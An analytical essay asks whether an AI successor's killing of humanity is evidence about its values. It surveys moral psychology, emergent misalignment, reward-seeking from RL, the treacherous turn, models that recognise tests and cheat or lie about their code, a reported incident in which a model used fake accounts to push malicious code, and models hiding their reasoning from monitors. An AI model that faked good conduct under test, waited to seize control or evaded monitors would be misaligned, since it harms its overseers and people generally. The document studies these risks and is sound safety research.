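Competition between AIs could make sparing humans a bigger sacrifice. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover is conflict between powerful AIs. If every AI expands a few days sooner, they gain almost nothing as a group, but one that gets a few days ahead of the others might win a much larger share. Suppose protecting humans for a month meant giving up 5% of what an AI would otherwise get. An AI that gave human survival a weight of 4%, which is enormous by the standards of this debate, could still let them die. The AIs would all do better by agreeing to wait, but they might fail to reach a deal for the same reasons that states go to war. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares doubts that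 fights over resources will last long, because he expects one AI to get far enough ahead to end them quickly. Until that happens, an AI that has beaten humanity still has rivals, so we shouldn't judge it as if sparing humans were already as easy as it would be once those rivals were beaten.

One reader in the Redwood Research comments points out that an AI might care about whales and chimpanzees as much as it does about humans. It would then have to protect whole ecosystems, which could slow it down far more than building shelters for humans alone.

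An AI might also care enough about humans to spare them but never get around to it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to whatever else they are doing, even when acting would take almost no effort. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion would probably manage better, but if it didn't, humans could die even though it valued them more than the resources needed to spare them. This explanation is plausible only if the successor never had to consider whether to spare humans, so it fails if people spent years begging it to stop.

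## Whether restraint and good ends occur together

A successor that kills helpless people to avoid a trivial sacrifice lacks restraint, but it might still want to fill the galaxies with happy, interesting lives. To conclude that it would waste the galaxies, we need a reason to think that restraint and good ends tend to occur together.

Suppose half of all possible successors have good ends, half have restraint, and every successor without restraint kills humanity. The columns below show three ways the two traits could be related, with invented numbers:

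| | Unrelated | Linked | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good ends, restraint** | 25% | 35% | 15% |
| **Good ends, no restraint** | 25% | 15% | 35% |
| **Bad ends, restraint** | 25% | 15% | 35% |
| **Bad ends, no restraint** | 25% | 35% | 15% |
| **Chance of good ends after a killing** | 50% | 30% | 70% |

The unrelated column matches the earlier example of a hundred successors, where killing left the odds on good ends unchanged. That result doesn't depend on half of successors having restraint. If only a tenth of those with good ends and a tenth of those without had it, far more successors would kill, but half of the killers would still have good ends.

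In the linked column, 70% of successors with good ends have restraint and 70% of those with bad ends don't. Killers with good ends (15%) and killers with bad ends (35%) together make up 50% of all successors, so 15 / 50 = 30% of killers have good ends. In the reversed column, a massacre would be evidence that the successor has good ends. The moral views of one group of people follow this reversed pattern, although it sounds absurd.

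A successor with good ends usually has less reason to kill, a ground for pessimism that the table leaves out. If all unrestrained successors with bad ends killed, but only half of those with good ends did, the chance that a successor that killed has good ends would fall to 33% in the unrelated column and 18% in the linked one.

Nobody can survey successors, so the evidence about which column is right has to come from humans and current AI models.

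### Killing one person to save five

In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a footbridge into its path. Psychologists often call pushing the "utilitarian" answer, which suggests that people who choose it care more than others about the greater good. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested this in four online studies of American adults.

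The 194 people in the first study judged four dilemmas like this one and answered questionnaires about empathy and psychopathic attitudes, such as not caring about life's losers. Approval of the killings correlated at 0.29 with psychopathic attitudes and at −0.14 with empathic concern, though the second correlation was not quite statistically significant. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) People who approved of the killings were also more lenient about business misconduct, such as an executive padding an expense account by $3,000 a year.

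In the second study, 283 people said how much of an imaginary $100 bonus they would give anonymously to a charity for the developing world. Those who approved of more killings offered slightly less, with a correlation of −0.12. The correlation shrank to −0.07 and was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for psychopathic attitudes. Participants were also more likely to approve of killing when it would save their own lives as well as other people's, although a true utilitarian would give no special weight to their own survival.

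Kahane and colleagues also asked 190 people about real moral questions, including whether the rich should help people in poor countries and whether we should make sacrifices for future generations. The answers barely correlated with judgments about the killings. In the last study, the researchers told 232 people explicitly that the impartial choice would do more good, and again found almost no correlation. Participants could also donate some of a real $1 bonus. Those who refused to kill didn't give significantly more, but 41% of participants gave nothing, so the sums may have been too small to reveal a difference.

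If we treat refusing to kill as a rough measure of restraint, and impartial concern for others as a rough measure of good ends, these results look most like the column where the two are unrelated. People who would push the stranger are a little more callous on average, but they have about the same views as everyone else on helping distant strangers.

### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, introduced a questionnaire that measures the two attitudes separately. People rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five measure "impartial beneficence", the view that we should promote everyone's well-being equally, even at great personal sacrifice. One is that it is wrong to keep money we don't really need if donating it would greatly help others.

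The other four statements measure acceptance of "instrumental harm", which means harming some people to benefit a larger number. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* reprints them. One is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds. Another is that a short period of political oppression is acceptable if nothing else could secure people's overall happiness. A well-meaning but coercive successor might give a similar excuse.

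Among ordinary people, scores for beneficence and acceptance of harm are independent. People with more empathic concern and more concern for future generations tend to score higher on beneficence and lower on acceptance of harm, so we might expect the two scores to move in opposite directions. Presumably something else offsets this by moving them in the same direction. For example, a willingness to ignore convention and think about consequences might make people more accepting of both large donations and useful killings.

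Among moral philosophers, however, Kahane and colleagues found that the two scores are closely associated. The most impartial philosophers tend to be the most willing to accept harm for the greater good, which is the reverse of restraint and good ends occurring together. This pattern might be the better guide to a superintelligence, which could work out the implications of its moral views much more thoroughly than an online survey respondent.

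But presumably none of the philosophers in the sample has ends as bad as a paperclip maximizer's. The scale also covers only harm that helps more people than it hurts, and a successor with bad ends can kill without believing that it serves the greater good. The philosophers' answers are therefore a reason to expect that some successors with good ends would kill, but they don't show that successors with bad ends are less likely to.

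*The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, a paper on a French version of the questionnaire, discusses research suggesting that most people who approve of sacrificing someone do so more because they are weakly sensitive to moral rules than because they are strongly interested in consequences. If so, approval of killing is mostly evidence about a person's restraint.

### How strong a link would have to be

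We can compare these correlations with the linked column by splitting people into halves on each trait. If both traits follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, someone in the worse half on one trait has this chance of being in the better half on the other:

1/2 − arcsin(r) / π

To bring the chance down to 30%, r must be about 0.59. The first study by Kahane and colleagues provides all but the top row below, which comes from the second:

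| Traits compared | Correlation | Chance of being in the better half on the second trait, if in the worse half on the first |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to kill in dilemmas, and giving away an imagined bonus | 0.12 | 46% |
| Refusing to kill in dilemmas, and lacking psychopathic attitudes | 0.29 | 41% |
| Condemning business misconduct, and empathic concern | 0.29 | 41% |
| Condemning business misconduct, and lacking psychopathic attitudes | 0.58 | 30% |

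A successor that kills people to get the sunlight falling on their fields is more like someone who cheats for personal gain than someone who pushes a stranger to his death to save five others, so the bottom two rows are the better comparison. The last row probably exaggerates the link, because the questionnaire on psychopathic attitudes partly measures the same tolerance of selfish conduct.

If humans are any guide, killing for selfish reasons should moderately lower our estimate of how good a successor's ends are, while killing for the greater good should hardly change it.

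Most people draw a much stronger conclusion, that someone who shows restraint can be trusted. Across five studies, *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) found that people prefer partners who refuse to sacrifice one person to save several, rate them as more moral and trustworthy, and trust them more in games played for money. But these findings don't show that the trust is warranted.

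Rewarding visible restraint also gives untrustworthy people a reason to show it. If developers and customers prefer AIs that condemn all killing, developers will train AIs to condemn it, whatever their other goals are. Visible restraint may therefore become weaker evidence of other values as people reward it more.

### Care for insiders, violence towards outsiders

How willing people are to kill also depends on who would die. *Sidetracked by trolleys* cites experiments in which people's answers changed depending on whether the victims were foreigners or compatriots, strangers or relatives, and animals or humans. Someone can therefore be strongly restrained towards one group and hardly at all towards another.

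Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, suggest how care for insiders and hostility to outsiders might have evolved together. In their simulation, people can inherit altruism (helping the group at their own expense), parochialism (hostility to other groups), or both. Parochial people provoke more wars, and groups with many parochial altruists are better at winning them. Under conditions meant to resemble early human life, neither trait would survive alone, but the two could spread together.

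In a population like this, violence towards outsiders would be a sign of generosity within the group. The simulation shows only that human altruism could have evolved this way. The result would apply best to AIs that had competed in groups, such as teams of AI workers whose companies copied the winning teams and shut down the losing ones. An AI that had never belonged to a group wouldn't have been through this kind of selection.

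Ancient Athens is a real example of the combination. According to the historian Thucydides, the Athenians besieged the island of Melos in 416 BC because it refused to join their empire. After Melos surrendered, they killed all the men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery, and sent 500 settlers to take the land.

Yet Athens gave its male citizens an equal vote, raised the orphans of its war dead at public expense, and put on the plays of Sophocles and Euripides. A few months after the massacre at Melos, Euripides staged *The Trojan Women*, about the captives of a sacked city waiting to learn who would own them. Someone who judged the Athenians only by the massacre would not have predicted that they would watch such a play, or that people would still perform it 2,400 years later.

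But this person would have been right about how Athenians treated the powerless. Tens of thousands of slaves lived in and around the city, many of them working in its silver mines, and women couldn't vote. The massacre was a fairly good guide to life at the bottom of Athenian society, but a poor guide to what its citizens would create. The same might be true of how a successor replaces humans. If so, the value of its future would depend on how many of its minds lived like Athenian citizens and how many lived like slaves.

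Restraint can also change while ends stay the same. Eleven years before Melos, the Athenian assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a city that had rebelled. The assembly reversed its decision the next day, and a ship carrying the new orders arrived just in time to stop the massacre, although the Athenians still executed the leaders of the revolt. Athens's culture and ambitions can't have changed much in a day.

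Athens shows that good ends and mass killing can coexist in a real society as well as in a thought experiment. But it is only one city, and it is famous partly because its achievements were so unusual, so we can't infer from it how often conquerors build good societies.

### AI models that go wrong in many ways at once

Researchers can give an AI model one bad trait and see which others appear, which they can't do with people. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow set of about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user.

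The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated eradicating humans. On eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

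One comparison model learned from secure code and stayed well behaved. Another learned from the same insecure code as the misaligned model, but the user in each example said they needed it for a computer security class, and this model hardly ever gave misaligned answers. The security holes alone therefore didn't seem to cause the misalignment. The misaligned model appeared to learn something from the assistant's apparent willingness to harm the user.

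This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the linked column. Training taught the model to act against the people it was working for, a small failure of restraint, and the model then also expressed terrible ends.

A common explanation is that a language model learns from human writing what different kinds of people are like. Insecure code fits a malicious character, so training on it strengthens that character, including its other traits. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) mentions related research arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on a single task. If the explanation is right, restraint and good ends could be linked in AIs because they are linked in human writing about people.

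### How far to trust these experiments

Later research has raised doubts about the size of the effect and its explanation. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers with different AI judges and scoring rules, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material. Training on unpopular tastes in art led to misalignment in 5.9% of its coherent answers, and training on toilet humour in 4.5%. A low rate of misaligned answers might therefore mean only that unusual training has disturbed the model.

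The classroom comparison may not be reliable either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports twelve training runs in which models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.3% of the time, while those trained on the "educational" version did so 4.5 to 8% of the time. The margins of error overlap a great deal, but if the apparent intent behind the code were what mattered, we would expect the educational version to produce fewer misaligned answers.

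Training on insecure code doesn't affect every model in this way. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that in two families of open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, such training caused emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for coding. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before harmful training to partly predict how misaligned its answers would become. A model's characteristics before such training seem to affect which traits will change together.

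Domingues and colleagues provide the best evidence that the effect is real. They trained eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause it, and tested them with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers. Bad behaviour hardly increased in those models.

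But they also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. They cite earlier research in which training on insecure code led mainly to seeking control and violating privacy, while training on wrong advice led to directly harmful recommendations. Bad traits come in groups, but different training produces different groups, so we can't infer from one bad trait which others a model has.

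A model's description of itself can also differ from its behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful material. Among the versions that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others identified as aligned AI systems. A malicious character would explain the first group better than the second.

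### Good traits that spread

If bad traits can spread from narrow training, good ones might too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual training with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The model then did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, and its average score across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher. In another run, the added conversations were all about health, but the model still improved on tests of deception and cheating in code.

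In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on a small open model from OpenAI but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 that did well on one alignment test did well on others. The average correlation between tests was only 0.107. By the formula used earlier, a model in the worse half on one test would have about a 47% chance of being in the better half on another.

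This may underestimate the link, because all of these models come from one company that was trying to make them behave well. Traits can look almost unrelated in a group like this even if they usually fail together when training goes badly wrong. A successor that exterminates humanity would presumably be the result of training that went badly wrong.

We learn little about whether restraint and good ends occur together by asking ordinary chatbots about their moral views. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) adapts the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale for language models and adds ten times as many statements as the original contains. Most of the models tested favour impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm, so they appear to have both good ends and restraint. But developers train models to give answers like these, so the results can't show whether a model that lost one trait would keep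 the other.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that after models discuss moral dilemmas in pairs or threes, they find it more acceptable to harm one person directly for the benefit of others than they do alone. A society of AIs might therefore show less restraint than its members would individually, even if they all still want the same future.

### Why training can link two traits or separate them

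Much of a modern AI's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this can spread traits that nobody meant to reward. They derive an equation that the geneticist George Price originally developed for evolution. For any trait that can be read off a model's answers, it says:

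change in the trait's average level = covariance of (how much more likely training makes an answer, how strongly the answer shows the trait)

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose a model succeeds in half of its attempts at a task and breaks a rule in 40% of them, made up of 30% that succeed and 10% that fail. Training makes each successful attempt 1.2 times as likely and each failed one 0.8 times as likely. Rule-breaking then rises to

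30% × 1.2 + 10% × 0.8 = 44%

even if the scoring ignores rules completely. Now suppose the model also mentions its love of music in 40% of attempts, split evenly between successes and failures. That stays at 40%, because 20% × 1.2 + 20% × 0.8 = 40%. After many rounds of this training, the model might have little restraint left and still love music. Killing by such an AI would tell us about its training tasks and very little about its ends.

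Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small language model that solved arithmetic problems. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the training run. The model earned rewards only for correct answers, never for agreement itself, yet the equation closely tracked changes in how easily wrong suggestions swayed the model.

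How common a trait is at the start also matters. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of training reinforces a behaviour in proportion to the share of attempts that show it, multiplied by how much better than average those attempts score. If two behaviours have the same scoring advantage, one that appears in 20% of attempts is reinforced twenty times as strongly as one that appears in 1%. Traits common in human writing therefore have a head start, which is some reason to expect good ends to survive unless later training works against them.

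This fits Davidson's distinction between an AI's cooperativeness and its long-term goals, since different parts of training could shape each. But training could also damage both at once by teaching an AI to care about its score. Such a reward-seeker would have ends worthless to everyone else, and would spare people only as long as it thought killing them would lower its score. If reward-seeking is the usual way training fails, the linked column is much closer to the truth.

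There is some evidence that reinforcement learning encourages reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to the open model Olmo 3 and did not find this effect.

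More varied training may favour reward-seeking, because different tasks reward different habits but trying to score well with the grader helps with nearly all of them. In a mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a general way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

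### From current models to a successor

Price's equation applies to a model of any size because it follows from the definitions of its terms. But we can't use it to predict which traits will help a far more capable AI succeed. Breaking rules might help a weak AI finish its tasks and get a stronger one caught, or the other way round.

The correlations probably won't be the same size in a successor. In humans, callousness and dishonesty may go together because of how our emotions develop, and an AI doesn't develop that way. Emergent misalignment could be a better guide, since a successor may begin by learning from human writing, as the models in those experiments did. But its later training could be vastly longer than their fine-tuning, and might replace the characters it learned from human writing with something people never wrote about.

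The experiments also mostly measure models' answers in conversations or their behaviour in short tasks, and some models recognise when they are being tested. None of the models had to choose between human survival and a goal it ranked higher, and nobody has observed how any of them would use the resources of a galaxy.

For now, it seems reasonable to expect a positive but modest link between restraint and good ends. Suppose someone gives the unrelated column a 50% chance of being right, the linked column 40% and the reversed column 10%. A killing would lower the chance that the successor has good ends from 50% to only 44%. If unrestrained successors with good ends also killed half as often as those with bad ends, that chance would fall to 28%. In this example, a killing is evidence of bad ends mainly because good ends give a successor less reason to kill, and less because good ends and restraint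 are linked.

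## Whether observed conduct reveals lasting dispositions

Even if restraint and good ends were closely linked, observing restraint would be little use if it was an act or didn't outlast the humans who benefited from it. Someone who has watched an AI treat people well for ten years still can't be sure whether it will do so when nobody can stop it, or whether the minds running the galaxies ten thousand years later will resemble it.

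### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes how watching an AI could mislead its makers. They keep it in a closed environment and will let it out only if it is friendly and cooperative. An AI with bad goals that is clever enough to understand this will act that way, because it can achieve far more once it is out. It keeps behaving well until humans can no longer stop it and then pursues the goals it had all along, a change Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

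Until bad systems turn against humans, they do the same things as good ones for different reasons, so the likelihood ratio stays close to one however long we observe them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good AIs never misbehave, nine in ten bad AIs are patient enough never to misbehave while they are weak, and the other tenth misbehave in 5% of tests. One clean test favours good values by only 1.005 to 1. After a hundred tests, nearly all the careless bad AIs have misbehaved at least once, but the ratio for an AI with a clean record is only 1.11 to 1. It will hardly rise further, because the patient ones pass every test while they are weak.

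A good track record can make people careless. In Bostrom's story, early AIs cause accidents because they aren't clever enough, and each smarter generation is more reliable. People reasonably conclude that smarter AIs are safer, which is true until an AI is smart enough to scheme.

An AI's conduct can change as it gains power even if it never pretended to have a different goal. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can only do this by behaving in ways that please the sponsor. Once it is strong enough, it can implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its goal stays the same throughout, but its early conduct is a poor guide to what it will do when it has more options.

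Misconduct by a weak AI is more informative than good conduct. An AI with bad intentions has good reason to hide them while humans can still punish it, and one with good intentions has little reason to hurt anybody. A weak AI that hurts people anyway probably has a real flaw, though the flaw might be poor judgment rather than bad values.

### Tests that models recognise

An AI with bad values can fake good behaviour only if it can tell when doing so matters. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception and able to recognise tests might try to appear harmless during them and behave differently once people start using it.

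AI models now often suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

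Months earlier, Anthropic had reported a much lower figure for its model Mythos Preview. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, in about 29% of transcripts the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The figure was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy, which matter most here. The two percentages come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure how fast models' awareness of being tested is growing.

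A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently because of it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to learn more by examining the model's internals. In 43% of audit transcripts, investigators linked a concrete choice Mythos 5.2 made to its internally treating the situation as a test, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

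A small experiment suggests that how often a model cheats can depend on whether it is told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the slightly older Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

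Fable 5.2 also hardly ever cheated in most of the other environments peralice tried, so rarely that peralice briefly wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. Closer inspection showed that the model had sometimes lied about which numbers its code used.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of good values when models can recognise tests. Suppose a bad model misbehaves in 40% of the tests it doesn't recognise and 2% of those it does, while a good model misbehaves in 1% of both. If models recognise 30% of tests, a pass favours good values by about 1.4 to 1. If they recognise 96%, a pass favours good values by only 1.03 to 1, even though the models' values haven't changed. A failed test still favours bad values by about 3.5 to 1 when models recognise 96% of tests, compared with 29 to 1 when they recognise 30%.

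A model that notices tests does not necessarily have bad values, because any sufficiently clever model would notice them. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude may say that it seems to be in a test, as cheema notes, but should still behave consistently. A model that followed those guidelines perfectly could suspect a test every time and still be trustworthy.

It can be hard to tell why a model behaved well, even with full access to it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. If researchers can't settle this for a model they can run thousands of times, it would be much harder to settle for a successor whose transition to power happens once.

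### Values that change after the transition

In Barnett's 2023 scenario, almost all of the AIs are genuinely happy to work for humans at first. Environmental pressures and cultural evolution change what they want only after humans have ceded power. An observer at the time of the handover could judge the AIs' dispositions correctly and still be wrong about what they would want later.

One reader asked Barnett why AIs that cared about remaining loyal would let their values drift. If an AI's own values merely resemble ours, small changes can add up uncorrected. But an AI that tries to do what humans would want after careful thought has a reason to correct itself, because humans would want it to notice when it was misunderstanding them. Other AIs could also watch for any that suddenly stopped caring.

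Barnett replied that humans don't prevent their own values from drifting. To stop the drift, they would have to brainwash people or restrict what adults can say, and private conversation and thought would still cause a lot of change. Each step of the drift also looks harmless, and many people consider some of the change moral progress. The reader thought these obstacles would mostly be smaller for AIs, since their makers can choose designs that resist change and can control what the AIs see.

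If AIs peacefully replace humans, though, a loyal AI will eventually be unable to check its values by asking humans what they want. After the last human dies, it will have only records and its own predictions, and no human could correct those predictions if they slowly went wrong. The AI might decide to preserve human wishes as it last understood them, or that it no longer had anyone to be loyal to.

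Competition could change a society's values even if no individual AI's values changed. Farming spread across most of the world partly because it fed more people on the same land, whether or not people preferred to live that way. Similarly, AIs whose values helped them gather resources and make more AIs might come to outnumber the rest.

The usual reply is that a patient AI can compete now and enjoy itself later. An AI that cared only about music could work as hard as its most ambitious rival for a million years and then devote everything it had gained to music. But it would have to make sure that its copies and descendants still cared about music, while an AI that didn't mind how its descendants turned out could skip this effort. Suppose two AI societies start out the same size, but the one that works to preserve its values grows by 1.8% a year and the other by 2%. After a thousand years,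 the second society would be about seven times as large as the first.

Competition wouldn't necessarily make a successor's values worse. It could reduce kindness, but it would also put a society that turned its factories into paperclips at a disadvantage. Competition might also end early. If one AI controlled everything, or if AIs could copy their goals exactly and enforce agreements with one another, the values that existed at the transition could last indefinitely.

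How much we can learn from the manner of replacement depends heavily on whether the successor's ends later change. Suppose humans conclude from its conduct that it has an 80% chance of having good ends. If those ends never change, the chance is still 80% in a billion years. But if there is a 5% chance each century that new ends replace them, and half of the possible replacements are good, the chance of good ends falls to 68% after a thousand years and to almost exactly 50% after ten thousand. A massacre would become less informative about the successor's later values at the same rate.

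### Factions among successors

A single AI's values can change over time, and a society of AIs might never have shared one set of values. If one faction killed humanity, its conduct might reveal little about the values of the others.

Suppose a society has a hundred independent factions, any one of which could kill all humans. In a fairly decent society, each faction has a 1% chance of being willing to do it. In a more callous one, each has a 5% chance. Humans would die 63% of the time in the decent society and 99% of the time in the callous one, so learning that they had died would raise the odds that the society was callous by a factor of only about 1.6. Even in the callous society, about 95 of the factions, on average, would be unwilling to kill humans.

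Under these assumptions, peace would be far more informative than violence, the reverse of the usual pattern. The chance that no faction would kill is about 37% in the decent society and 0.6% in the callous one, so peace would favour the decent society by 62 to 1.

But the calculation assumes that nobody can stop a violent faction. If the factions watch one another closely, humans might survive even in an entirely callous society, because each faction would fight any other that tried to take Earth. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, countries set aside their territorial claims and kept their armies out of Antarctica, but this doesn't show that their governments cared about the animals there. Humans might live in peace for similar reasons, and then die when one faction grew strong enough to ignore the rest.

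The factions also might not be independent. One faction's willingness to kill would be strong evidence about all of them if most were copies of the same model, but much weaker evidence if they came from different models, even ones made by the same company. AISI found, for example, that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage in tests about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did and was more likely to produce outputs that misrepresented its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to share these behaviours. A successor that came to power with one generation of AIs might soon consist mostly of another.

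We could learn more from how the other factions respond to a massacre than from the massacre itself. They might try to prevent it, punish the killers, or quietly divide up the vacant land. A faction that could kill all humans despite the others' resistance would probably also have a lot of influence over what happened next, so the majority's innocence might not improve the outcome much.

### Evidence that arrives in time

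How a successor treats people is most informative once they can no longer resist it. By then, they have lost the power to choose another successor if this one turns out to be bad.

They would need to find a substitute beforehand. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants AIs eventually to make most high-stakes decisions, but says humans should first have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. That evidence could come from consistently friendly behavior in important situations where the AIs could misbehave, or from researchers reading the AIs' motives from their internal workings. The AIs should also be intelligent, good at philosophy, coherent, and willing to revise their values, and they should have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company.

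Bentham's Bulldog thinks AIs are already nicer and friendlier than people. But companies can retrain today's AIs and customers can switch to a rival, so Bostrom would expect most of this friendliness from good and bad systems alike. Friendliness is much better evidence of an AI's lasting dispositions when misbehaviour is a real option.

AISI's own testing shows what one model did with such an option. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet and lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum, the model used fake accounts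 to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in simulation to find out why. The model often gave invalid justifications for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A successor that found it convenient to believe humans weren't real could be just as dangerous as one that knew they were.

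The same incident is much weaker evidence of restraint. Mythos 5 took no such action in the other 34 runs, but it may not have considered doing so, or may not have needed to.

Even a model that knowingly passes up a real chance to misbehave may only be waiting for a better one. Suppose an AI with bad goals thinks it has a 20% chance of one day controlling everything. It could steal ten million dollars now with a 99% chance of getting away with it, but its developers will delete it if they catch it. The 1% risk of deletion lowers its chance of control by 0.2 percentage points, which matters far more to it than ten million dollars. It will stay honest unless the money would raise its chance of control by more than that.

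Good conduct reveals more about an AI's dispositions when the AI has little to gain by waiting to misbehave. A model that expects its developers to replace it next month, and doesn't expect its replacement to share its goals, has much less reason to wait. If it still turns down a good opportunity to misbehave that it believes is real, it is unlikely to be holding out for a better one.

Gradually giving AIs more responsibility also helps, because each step tempts bad AIs that are too impatient to wait for a better opportunity. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a period in which humans make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AIs before handing those decisions over. But the final step always offers a larger prize than any earlier one. Giving an AI a real chance to take over the world would reveal a great deal about its motives, but humans couldn't safely run that test.

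Reading an AI's motives directly would avoid this problem, since researchers wouldn't need to tempt it. Reading the reasoning that models write out as they work is one easy method, but it is becoming less dependable. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier models. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could presumably also do some of its scheming that way. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

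Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make AIs possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Examining a model's internal activity, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2, doesn't depend on what the model writes. This method could be the best substitute for seeing how an AI treats helpless people, but researchers would have to show that it can find bad motives in a system cleverer than they are.

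Developers can also use what they know about how they made a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that hidden, severe misalignment is very unlikely in its models, partly from its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model's training history is useful because the model can't fake it, though it will be less informative about AIs that other AIs have designed.

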